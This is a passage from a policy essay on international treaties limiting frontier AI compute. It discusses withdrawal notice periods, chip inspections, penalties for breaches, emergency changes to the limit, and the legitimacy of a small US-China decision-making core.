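A notice period of twelve months for withdrawal, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, gives inspectors time to disable a departing state's chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months, so that if an outsider that was far behind buys enough chips to catch up, members can leave before it overtakes them. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months. The longer period suits adherents better, because they would be receiving chips that they might otherwise keep when they left. It may be too long for a developer state facing a new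 rival, and that state would probably ignore it.

### What happens when something goes wrong

If the host refused an inspection, the core would stop new chip sales once the 24 hours had passed, but the host would still have thousands of chips and could train a prohibited model within days. The agreement would therefore need a way to shut down existing clusters. It could require inspectors on site from the day the chips arrived, and eventually use chips that the core could disable remotely. Scher and colleagues go further and would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against any state trying to build superintelligence. Many governments would hesitate to accept chips on those terms.

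The host might also have a legitimate reason to refuse, such as a military computer on the same site. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for less intrusive inspections at sensitive facilities and gives the inspected state a say in choosing the inspectors. But the host would have a strong complaint if the developer states could veto inspections of themselves. A fairer rule would exclude every state from decisions about inspecting its own territory.

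Suppose the host admits the inspectors, and they discover that a local company has secretly trained a model above the limit. Scher and colleagues would give an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. If the government had not known about the training and stopped the company once it found out, extra monitoring might be enough. If the government had helped the company, the host should lose its status and its chips. A purely political promise would give the core little legal basis for taking the chips, so the host should sign a binding inspection agreement before it receives any.

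The core might hesitate to punish a useful trading partner, as the United States hesitated for years over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. To keep one friendly government from protecting an offender, suspension could take effect automatically when the technical body confirmed a deliberate breach, unless both developer states agreed to lift it.

Finally, the core may have no time to consult anyone if it lowers the limit to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP because a smaller model has shown dangerous abilities. In that case, the host should obey immediately, hear the reasons within the 30 days that an emergency change lasts, and comment before the core makes the change permanent. The host could then give notice to leave, but would have to respect the lower limit until its clusters were disabled.

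Before raising the limit, however, the core should always have to consult adherents and associates, publish its evidence and wait several months. A higher limit would help the developer states' own companies and expose everyone to more risk, and it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require one. Finke discusses linking such increases to conditions agreed in advance, such as the approval of an expert council, which would make it harder for the core to act in its own commercial interest.

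### The legitimacy of a small core

Even if all this worked, a few governments would make decisions about a technology that could affect everyone. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population. They have the leading AI companies, so they could write rules that preserved their lead and present those rules as safety measures. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries some control over AGI.

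Governments have objected to such arrangements before. *Lit review of some international organisations*, a forum post, says that developing countries began to oppose weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of them still supported it in development banks and commodity agreements, perhaps because they gained something concrete from those bodies. The post also cites Blake and Payton's study of about 300 international organisations, which found that small organisations and security organisations were more likely to require unanimity. A small core with vetoes would therefore be fairly normal for a security agreement, though it could still be unfair to the countries outside the core.

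The best defence of graded participation is that a universal body might never agree on a limit, or that the United States and China might refuse to obey a limit they could not control. This justifies letting a small core of governments make urgent or secret decisions, such as lowering the limit or inspecting a suspected site, but not letting them decide alone how to share the benefits or when the world is ready for more powerful models. All parties could vote on those questions without seeing inspection reports.

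Where the core states decide alone, other states could have consultation rights. Under the MIRI draft, every party would send a representative to the division that defines prohibited research, and any party could recommend amendments. The council would have to consider the recommendations but could reject all of them. Consultation can correct mistakes, such as a research ban that accidentally covers medical software, but it doesn't protect a state when the core states understand its objection and disregard it.

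Published reasons would help somewhat more. The council would have to send all parties an explanation of any amendment it proposed, including its expected effects. If it also had to give this explanation to adherents and the public, outside experts could challenge weak arguments. However, the core would have to withhold some evidence, and those omissions would be hardest to accept in the most important decisions.

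Scheduled reviews can shift power, as they did in Intelsat. The United States obtained favourable terms quickly in 1964 by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and ended the American company COMSAT's control over management. The MIRI draft has a much weaker form of review. All parties would be invited to a conference every three years, but the conference could not change the agreement.

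Timing is a bigger problem for AI than it was for satellites. Forethought's proposed AGI project would renegotiate its terms no later than five years after AGI is developed, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then the founders might have made the most important decisions and gained an advantage that no other country could challenge. A useful review would have to come before then, perhaps after two or three years.

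It would also need a default that put pressure on the core if a review failed. If the whole agreement expired instead, companies could prepare to resume large training runs on the expiry date, a danger Finke raises about fixed time limits. A better default would keep the training limit in force but transfer the core's powers to a council elected by all the parties. The United States and China would then have a reason to negotiate, although they might refuse to sign an agreement with such a clause.
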